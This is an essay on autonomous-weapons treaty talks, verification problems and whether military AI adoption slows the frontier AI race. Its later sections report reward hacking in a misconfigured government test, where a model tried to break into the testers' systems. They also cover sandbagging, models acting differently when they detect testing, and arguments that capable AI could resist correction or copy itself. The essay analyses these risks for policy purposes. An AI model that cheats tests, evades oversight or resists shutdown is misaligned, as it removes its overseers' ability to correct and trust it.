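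The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than campaigners feared. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later this led to a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, which it could adopt by a two-thirds vote, while the Geneva mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding and gives every member a veto. The CCW's most recent protocol, adopted in 2003 on unexploded munitions, also began as an "instrument" of undecided status. A binding protocol is therefore still possible, but only if Russia and the United States both change their minds.

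### What the main powers want

**The United States** opposes binding rules. It voted against the October resolution and, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Its position has hardened since 2023, when it voted for a General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about the weapons but did not call for a treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for wording everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

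Russia also voted against the resolution. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported resistance at September's expert meeting from Russia and the United States, which both argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia went further in Geneva by refusing any negotiations, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept them.

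**China** expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian's report, and was not one of the five countries that voted no. But it defines the weapons very narrowly in its official papers. In 2018 it listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Nobody could have stopped the Zaporizhzhia drone after launch, but nothing suggests that it was learning. A protocol that banned only weapons with all five characteristics would probably not have covered that drone, and China could support such a protocol without giving up much.

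The same report lists **Ukraine** among the European and NATO-aligned states that were open to a protocol, and Ukraine did not vote against the resolution either. Neither position commits it to any particular prohibition. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets, so it would give up more under a strict rule than most of the treaty's supporters would.

Reports differ on what **the main European states** wanted. The Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and Germany an "international instrument". Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, which compares the news coverage, offers a way to reconcile them by suggesting that the three governments proposed negotiations that left open whether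 an agreement would be binding. This middle position fits a 2022 paper to the CCW in which France, Germany and five other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the others. Britain seems the most reluctant of the three, since EU diplomats named it among the countries resisting binding rules.

### Why verification is hard

Even governments that wanted a treaty would have trouble checking whether others obeyed it. Suppose a factory makes drones with a camera, a small computer and software that recognises vehicles. The software marks each vehicle on the pilot's screen and waits for the pilot to approve an attack. An engineer could remove the approval step with a small code change and send the new version to every drone overnight, and inspectors who visited before and after would see identical drones.

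Inspectors would have to read a drone's targeting code to check whether it complied with limits on autonomy. Few governments would allow that, because the code shows how the drone identifies targets and what level of confidence it requires before attacking, which would help an enemy build decoys. The inspectors would also learn only what software the drone was running that day. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build and is visible in satellite photographs.

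Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the operator's console would store what the operator saw, the order to fire and the time. A program would then compute a short code from the record, and the government would give this code to an international agency. The agency could not work out the record from the code, but changing a single pixel of the record would change the code. If someone later accused the government of an unlawful attack, it would have to hand over a record that matched the code.

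This would stop a government from fabricating a record of a human decision after a complaint. It would not expose an operator who approved targets without looking, or a government that faked its records at the time of the attack. It would also work badly under jamming, when armies most want autonomy, because the record would end when the link failed. The agency could then see whether a person had chosen a target beforehand, but not whether the drone had attacked that target.

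Wreckage can also provide evidence, as the unencrypted software in Zaporizhzhia did. But a treaty that made such evidence embarrassing would give armies a good reason to encrypt their software.

### Limits on use, targets and numbers

| Limit | Example | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A person must approve each attack | Stored records, if governments share them | Approval can become a formality |
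| Use | No autonomous attacks in cities | Where a drone struck, but not always who was steering | The attacker can say a pilot was in control |
| Targets | No autonomous attacks on people | Software in captured drones, and who was killed | People are often inside or near permitted targets |
| Numbers | A cap on large uncrewed aircraft | Satellite images and visits to bases | Piloted aircraft would count too |
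| Numbers | A cap on small drones | Very little | Civilian factories can make more |

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees much of humanitarian law, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that attack people and restricting others to targets that are military by nature, such as battle tanks. Under that rule, an autonomous drone would not have been allowed to attack the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC again asked for action during the conference, in its *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

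A ban on attacking people is easier to state than a general requirement for "human control", but checking compliance isn't simple. A drone has to recognise people to avoid civilians, so finding that ability in a captured drone would not prove that it targeted people. Investigators would need to see what the software did after it recognised someone. The ban would also still allow a drone to destroy a truck with people in it.

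Caps on numbers suit large weapons much better than small ones. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so a cap of 100,000 would be an 11-day supply, and a country with big factories could exceed it within weeks of a war starting. Long-range uncrewed aircraft are easier to count because they need runways and hangars, and the United States and Russia have experience counting each other's bombers. A cap on these aircraft would have to include both piloted and autonomous ones, because it is easy to convert one into the other. It would still reduce the risk of a surprise attack on missile launchers or airfields, which is one of the more serious dangers.

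### A ban that held and a rule that failed

Arms control does not always depend on verification. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but changed its policy shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol. The protocol does not provide for inspections, yet no army seems to have used such lasers on any scale since.

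Rules for submarines failed even though violations were easy to see. The main naval powers agreed in 1930 and 1936 that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany joined in 1936. A submarine usually had to surface to obey, which gave up its main protection, and many merchant ships carried guns and radios in wartime. Germany gradually dropped the restrictions after 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

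The biggest difference was how much military capability a country lost by complying. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still shoot the same soldiers and keep the lasers it used to measure distances and guide bombs, but submarines that obeyed the submarine rule were much less useful for attacking merchant shipping.

A requirement that a person approve every attack, even after jamming cuts the link, looks more like the submarine rule. An army that obeyed it would lose many drones before they could hit a target, and would be tempted to stop obeying as soon as its enemy did. A rule that a jammed drone may attack only a target its pilot has already chosen, and must otherwise crash somewhere harmless, would be a much smaller military handicap. It would still have forbidden the attacks on Kyiv in which jammed drones searched for something to hit. Russia might have broken it anyway, but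 would have had a weaker military excuse for doing so.

The laser ban was also easier to adopt because armies did not yet depend on the weapon, whereas both sides in Ukraine already use drones with some autonomy and are adding more.

### Narrower agreements

Governments can most easily keep a promise not to do something they already don't want to do. On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, which makes the promise credible but limits its effect. It doesn't provide for inspections or define control, and it would allow AI to produce the warning on which a president acts.

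The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch was a joint political statement, not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. During the Geneva conference, the United States said that President Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. That subject is broader than nuclear launch, but a discussion is not a commitment and doesn't formally renew the 2024 statement. A written version endorsed by both current presidents, with an agreed list of the steps a person must take before a launch, would be a modest improvement.

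Hotlines help only if leaders have time to use them and the other side answers. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which an important message from the Soviet leader took nearly 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. Two swarms could destroy each other before either government could call the other. A call afterwards could still keep the governments from sending larger forces, by letting one tell the other that its software had made a mistake. But in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

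Rules for encounters could prevent some of these clashes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their manoeuvres. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could set minimum distances and require a signal from any vessel whose weapons might fire automatically. Other ships could see whether a vessel kept its distance, so that rule would be easier to check than one about code. In December 2016, with no such agreement in place, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and kept it for five days. Seizing a crewed boat would have been far more serious.

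Scharre has also proposed a military version of the stock market's circuit breakers. Suppose two programs each answer an attack with 25% more shots than they received, starting with four. After 20 volleys, they would have fired about 1,370 shots in total. If the program that fired first had to stop and ask a person once it had fired 20 shots, it would reach that limit on its third volley. The other program would reply once more, and the exchange would pause after about 45 shots because that program would have no new attack to answer.

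In this example only one side needs the circuit breaker, so a government could adopt it without a treaty or trust in its rival. It would not work against an enemy who attacked on purpose and kept firing during the pause, so armed forces would want to exempt weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and would need to choose the limit carefully. But it seems the most promising of these measures against the accidental escalation that Altmann and Sauer describe.

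### A treaty without the main military powers

Because the consensus rule gives Russia and the United States a veto, many supporters want to negotiate elsewhere. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like the one that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that such treaties can take as little as 15 months.

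Governments could also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt one without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. This is a good argument against waiting for every major power to agree, because countries can join a treaty later. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also give officials and arms companies in member states a clear rule to follow, and could forbid members to sell these weapons to anyone likely to pass them to armed groups.

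Opponents answer that such a treaty would have little effect, because most of its likely members don't make autonomous weapons in quantity, and the United States, Russia and Israel would stay out. The best evidence for this view is the mine ban treaty. Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia. A country may not stay long in a treaty that bans a useful weapon if its most dangerous neighbour keeps that weapon.

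The opponents seem right that an outside treaty would at first hardly restrain competition between the United States, China and Russia. They are less convincing about the spread of the weapons, because even a treaty without those three could make some exporters more careful, although it would do little about commercial parts unless China joined. Preparing a treaty would also put pressure on the CCW. Russia and the United States have little reason to compromise in Geneva if the alternative is another two years of talks, but they might prefer a protocol they helped write over a treaty written without them. Supporters could therefore use the time until 2028 to draft their own text, and adopt it if the CCW produces nothing binding.

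## Does fielding existing AI slow the race to build more capable AI?

Binding limits on autonomous weapons are unlikely before 2028, so the adoption strategy will probably bring at least some of the dangers its critics describe. It could still be the safer course if it slowed the frontier race enough to outweigh them, but the third premise of the substitution objection is that it would not.

Fielding existing AI could slow the race to build more capable AI by drawing money, engineers and political attention away from it. It could also have little effect, because the two competitions use different money and technology. Or it might speed the race up, if armed forces become customers for ever better models and governments grow reluctant to restrain the companies that build them.

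### Where the money comes from

Private money funds most of the race to build more capable AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up what five American companies expect to spend in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. The total of up to $828 billion is not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence.

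Military spending on AI is far smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to documents Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 at $1.8 billion.

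| Military spending | Amount | Compared with $828 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four frontier AI contracts, combined ceiling | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Pentagon AI request for 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| DAWG under the Senate's draft for 2027 | about $4 billion | 0.5% |
| DAWG as the Pentagon requested for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 6.6% |

Even the amount in the last row equals only about 24 days of the five companies' spending, and most of that amount would go to aircraft, drone defences and logistics, not AI models.

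The $828 billion overstates spending on the frontier race, since Amazon also builds warehouses, SpaceX builds rockets, and many data centres run existing models for customers. Even if only a quarter of it supported the development of new models, the four contracts would equal just 0.4% of that amount. The gap is also widening. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The increase alone, about $96 billion, exceeds the $75 billion that, by Bloomberg Government's count, the Pentagon requested for drones and drone defences for all of fiscal 2027.

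Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rough test of how much a frontier company needs military customers. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models, and the company has now asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its revenue still reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, it takes in $200 million, the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, in about 26 hours. Mowshowitz considers 45% growth disappointing for Anthropic, but mainly blames stronger competition and models that customers disliked.

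This is only one company, but its case shows that a company can lose the Pentagon's business and remain at the frontier. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and it warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

### Which frontier models the Pentagon uses

The 2025 contracts paid for prototypes in areas including "warfighting", logistics and intelligence. By September 2026, the US military was using models from three of the four companies and had nearly finished removing the fourth company's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the change on classified systems. GenAI.mil, in the table below, is the Pentagon's platform for everyday unclassified work.

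| Model | Military use in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | On GenAI.mil before the other two |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Classified networks, including Maven; on GenAI.mil since the end of August as a day-to-day assistant |
| xAI's Grok | Maven; on GenAI.mil since the end of August for general office productivity |
| Anthropic's Claude | Maven and other classified systems until the dispute; about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models by 10 September |

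GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the Pentagon has since offered ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff. Even that many users would bring in little revenue for a large AI company. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each of the 3 million (an invented price), it would spend $720 million a year, which is about four days of Anthropic's revenue.

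Weapons need a different kind of AI from frontier models. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn argued that software on board a weapon should be narrow and that large language models have no clear use there yet. Steckler similarly finds that the US military's AI consists mostly of narrow tools for processing data. A drone can recognise a tank with a computer that costs about $100, and improving its software does little to advance AGI. A race in autonomous drones could therefore run alongside the frontier race without speeding it up or slowing it down much.

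The overlap is much larger in offices and headquarters, which is awkward for the strategy's advocates. Armed forces might pay frontier companies for uses that Horowitz and Kahn recommended in 2025, such as logistics and acquisition paperwork, but mostly not for the autonomous weapons that most worry critics. An adoption strategy that avoided weapons would do less of the harm in premise 2, but it would probably support the frontier race slightly more.

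### How adoption could speed the frontier race

The Pentagon wants the newest models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake, because that supplier's model might not have "kept up with the frontier". He wants several suppliers because the leading supplier can change every month. A company that falls behind could therefore lose military users to a competitor, though civilian customers already put the same pressure on it.

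Other military demand has little to do with better models. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. The Pentagon could close much of that gap by improving its own computer systems, without anyone training a more capable model. This is good evidence for Horowitz and Kahn's view that adoption lags far behind invention.

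Military customers may affect safety more than speed. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This is a sensible request, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to an army. But companies could become used to loosening safeguards for an important customer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has already helped speed up military adoption while lowering safety standards.

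The political effect is harder to measure and may be larger. Transformer describes companies using the rivalry with China to seek public money and resist regulation. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Such arguments become more persuasive if the armed forces depend on the companies' products. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so it does not depend much on any one company, but it would be less willing to accept a rule that slowed all of them.

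The civilian half of the adoption strategy probably speeds the frontier race the most. Businesses that use more AI pay more to the companies that develop it. If government policy raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, the company would gain about $1.7 billion a quarter, more than eight times the ceiling of its old Pentagon contract. Horowitz and Kahn's strategy is meant to encourage this spending.

### Whether it could draw resources away

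The argument that fielding military AI diverts resources from frontier AI is weakest for money. Taxes pay for the Pentagon's drones, while companies and their investors pay for the data centres, so cutting spending on one does not free money for the other. Investors could move capital from frontier AI to defence companies, but at present frontier AI seems to be making it harder for defence companies to raise capital. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make capital more expensive for other businesses, which would include drone makers.

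A loss of confidence among investors could slow the frontier race much more than military adoption could. In the third quarter, four of the five companies spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, shares in the Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion, partly because of worries about AI spending. A crash might also make military contracts more important, because the Pentagon would still be buying after private customers cut back.

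Drone companies and frontier AI developers probably compete for some of the same engineers without leaving either short of staff. Engineers who move to a drone company stop working on frontier models, but fitting a vision system onto a small, cheap computer takes different skills from training a very large model, and few defence companies can match the pay at a leading AI company.

Political attention is the most promising kind of diversion. If a government believes it can stay secure without building AGI first, it has less reason to exempt AI companies from safety rules. The Trump administration has partly tested this idea, since several of its officials have doubted that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led White House AI policy, said that winning meant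 having the world run on American technology.

These beliefs did not lead to slower development. The administration removed regulations and sped up approval of data centres, partly because selling American AI to the world requires good models and a great deal of computing power. Transformer points out that the administration's approach also weakens the argument for keeping advanced chips from China. If a government that cares mainly about adoption sells more of those chips to its rival, the rival's frontier companies can advance faster.

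### What governments have chosen

American policy treats adopting AI and leading at the frontier as goals to pursue together. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". The plan also aims for "global dominance" in AI and calls for faster construction of the infrastructure that frontier companies need, so its omission of the term AGI, which CNAS (2025) welcomed, changed little. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, and Michael's comments show that the department expects to use frontier models to get there. Kahl and Mitre likewise recommend that the government make sure AI laboratories have enough computing power, data, talent and energy, and that the armed forces adopt what those laboratories produce.

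China is closer to choosing adoption. Its main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and its March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Chinese AI companies also seem to rely mainly on commercial customers. The Cipher Brief reports that Zhipu AI earns over 60% of its revenue from installing AI for businesses and MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to its models abroad.

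Yet Chinese companies have moved closer to the frontier under this policy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. This is the closest thing to a real test of the adoption strategy, and it suggests that a government's preference for adoption does not hold companies back. But nobody knows how fast those companies would have advanced under a government determined to build AGI first. They also spend far less than American companies, at least partly because they are short of advanced chips and capital.

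### How much slowing is plausible

As a rough estimate, suppose frontier progress depends on investment, and investment grows by 84% a year, as it did for the four companies in the third quarter. If the whole $54.6 billion request came out of frontier investment, that investment would be 6.6% lower and would reach any given level about six weeks later. This is close to the most that military spending could divert, because hardly any of that money would otherwise go to frontier companies. If armed forces instead bought an extra $5 billion of frontier AI a year and the companies invested all of it, investment would reach each level about four days sooner. If civilian adoption raised investment by 10%, it would reach each level about eight weeks sooner.

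The financial effects alone therefore range from speeding up the frontier race by about two months to slowing it by six weeks. Political effects could widen this to several months either way, depending on whether governments decide they can safely regulate frontier companies or rely on them too heavily as suppliers to restrain them. Little change seems the most likely result, so premise 3 of the substitution objection, that the strategy would not slow the frontier race much by itself, is probably right.

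The strategy could do more if it made an agreement on frontier development easier to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. Higher numbers are better for the government making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Government races | 4 | 2 |

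Each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. The 0 for holding back while the rival races reflects a belief that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy. If instead, as advocates of adoption argue, a country that uses ordinary AI well would be fairly secure even in second place, that 0 might become 2.5. A government whose rival races would then do better to hold back, because 2.5 is more than 2. But if its rival held back, it would still be tempted to race, because 4 is more than 3.

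Adoption could therefore reduce a government's fear of losing without removing its wish to win. An agreement could counter that wish with penalties for racing, such as lost access to chips or markets, that brought the 4 below 3. Horowitz and Kahn might call the 4 too high, because they doubt that building AGI first would bring lasting dominance. If both governments shared that doubt, they might hold back without penalties, but neither could be sure what the other believed.

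Governments would also have to bind the companies, which have their own reasons to race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company plans to use AI to build better AI, expects to lose to its competitors if it fails, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A government's decision to buy more drones is unlikely to make such a company stop.

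In one respect, such an agreement would be easier to check than limits on autonomous weapons, because a company can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, while a single change to a drone's code can remove the need for human approval. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting better training methods, which let a company build a stronger model with the same equipment. Even a modest rule could delay new models more than military adoption plausibly could by diverting investment. For example, if every leading company in both countries had to wait three months for outside tests before training its next model, that would delay each new model twice as long as moving the entire $54.6 billion out of frontier investment would.

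## Which race could do more harm?

Delaying the frontier race by a few weeks is worth little if that race is no more dangerous than an autonomous-weapons race. But if the frontier race could cause human extinction, even a small reduction in that risk might justify considerable extra danger from drones.

### What could go wrong in the frontier race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A country could lose the race, the race could cause a war between nuclear powers, or people could lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win. They think loss of control could be by far the worst of the three, and that scholars of international relations have neglected it because they mostly study narrower AI systems.

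The argument that people could lose control starts with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its behaviour looks right. Its trainers can see what it does but mostly not why, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A model might therefore behave well in training and differently once people rely on it. Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a very capable model with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to seek them and to resist correction. It could harm people without being hostile, merely by using resources they need. Turning it off might fail if it had copied itself to other computers or persuaded someone to leave it running.

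A race makes this more likely partly by removing the option to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers can safely handle AI up to some level of capability. Safety research raises that level, while frontier research brings actual systems closer to it. When tests show that the next system would exceed the safe level, developers have to wait. If competition prevents them from waiting, the tests lose most of their value. Faster development also leaves safety researchers less time to study and use each generation of models. They have half as long if companies replace their models every six months instead of every year.

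Alignment, which means making AI act as its developers intend, would remove only part of the danger. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Repeated disruptions could make societies collapse. Competition could lead people to hand power to AI gradually, through steps that each seemed sensible. Suppose each of the five dangers had an independent 2% chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be 9.6%, and perfect alignment would lower it only to 7.8%. The combined chance would be smaller if the dangers tended to occur together, which is plausible because all five depend on very capable AI.

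*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND, contains differing views on whether speed is the problem. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks it is, because companies that compete fiercely cut corners. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

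The political scientist Sarah Kreps fears a slow race more than a fast one. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress and are likely to misjudge it. If development were quick and fairly open, rivals would know more about each other, and AGI could help leaders forecast how a crisis would unfold. But Kreps concedes that a government that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and a race gives both sides more reason to hide it. Her argument also addresses war by miscalculation, so it does little to reassure anyone whose main worry is that developers will lose control of the AI.

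### How well people can control current models

Some of the evidence in late 2025 was encouraging. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time government testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same institute's findings, adds that models could deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, but that there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously or tried to copy themselves.

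The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. The institute, AISI, describes a hacking test that its staff had misconfigured, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Rendall and colleagues cite two other incidents from the summer of 2026, one during testing at OpenAI and one at the institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Kempkey and colleagues classify both as loss-of-control incidents.

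People were able to respond in each case, and the model in the faulty test was pursuing its assigned task rather than a secret plan. The incidents therefore support the argument's early steps, that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, more strongly than its last step, that people would be unable to stop it. However, a much more capable model might not trigger an alert.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. That weakens the reassurance from late 2025, because a model that recognised the test might have had a reason to behave. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, uses 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could get worse as AI becomes more capable and takes on longer tasks with less supervision.

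### Doubts about the danger

People disagree about how soon AI will be capable of escaping human control. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have since moved much earlier. Progress in 2026 has been so fast that a 15-year wait looks unlikely. Even if AGI took that long, the danger would only be postponed, although researchers would have more time to prepare.

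Others doubt that superintelligence could do what people fear. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that assuming it can do anything physics allows makes discussion pointless, because no policy could protect against it. He looks instead for tasks that no machine could do, such as predicting the route of a general who chooses it by tossing a coin in private, since the machine would lack the information it needs. He also thinks putting even a brilliant weapon design into service would require thousands of decisions by people and organisations that want different things.

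Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The reply is fair, but they misread Fearon as dismissing the threat. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems acting on their own would endanger the world. His essay is about what a country could gain from AGI, so it shouldn't count as evidence that people will keep control.

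Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which Rendall and colleagues quote, may still offer the best summary of the evidence. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the survey of experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That figure doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe, because an AI that sought power might fail to get it.

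### When losing seems worse than racing

Some people accept that the frontier race is dangerous and want to win it anyway. In an influential 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing down would also slow their work. Their strongest argument is that one country's restraint doesn't end the race. If China continued alone, the world would still risk losing control of AI, and the United States would have less say over how China managed that risk.

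Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government without intolerable losses. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in Washington.

A lead might not bring dominance, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival whose AI was at level 15, but not one whose AI was at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep because a rival can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Fearon argues that even a large lead wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. A country that feared American missile defences or submarine-hunting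 drones could hide its missile submarines in a large lake or smuggle warheads into American cities.

This argument is convincing about invasion, but it doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. Fearon himself expects AGI to help small groups make biological weapons and spread distrust within societies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise their prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because dominance is uncertain. The payoffs stay at 3 for mutual restraint and 0 for holding back while the rival races. A government then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race against one that races, getting 1 instead of 0.

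They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They also mention that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below zero. The payoff for holding back while the rival races would also fall, because the rival could still lose control of its AI. But it would probably fall by less, because a country racing alone would have less reason to hurry. Holding back could then be the better choice even against a rival determined to race.

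### The two races on five measures

| | Race in autonomous weapons | Frontier race |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible outcome | A nuclear war that kills billions | Human extinction, or permanent loss of control |
| Likelihood | Small harms are certain; a great war seems unlikely | Very uncertain, with expert opinion sharply divided |
| Can people reverse it? | Mostly, although leaked software can't be recalled | Probably not, once a superintelligence has escaped |
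| Warning time | Years for the build-up, minutes in a crisis | Perhaps years, but possibly only weeks or months |
| Can outsiders check and limit it? | Large aircraft, yes; small drones and software, hardly | Large data centres, yes; better training methods, hardly |

The frontier race is worse on the first and third measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow an eventual recovery, from existential harms, which allow none. It classes nuclear war as a catastrophe. Governments could still sign a treaty after a terrible war with autonomous weapons, as they did on poison gas after the First World War, but an existential disaster would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake.

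The main difference in judging how likely each race is to do harm is the kind of evidence available. Drones that choose their own targets have already killed people, and false alarms and arms build-ups have long histories. No AI has ever taken power from people, so estimates of that risk depend on theory and on the behaviour of much weaker systems, and the risk could be tiny or large.

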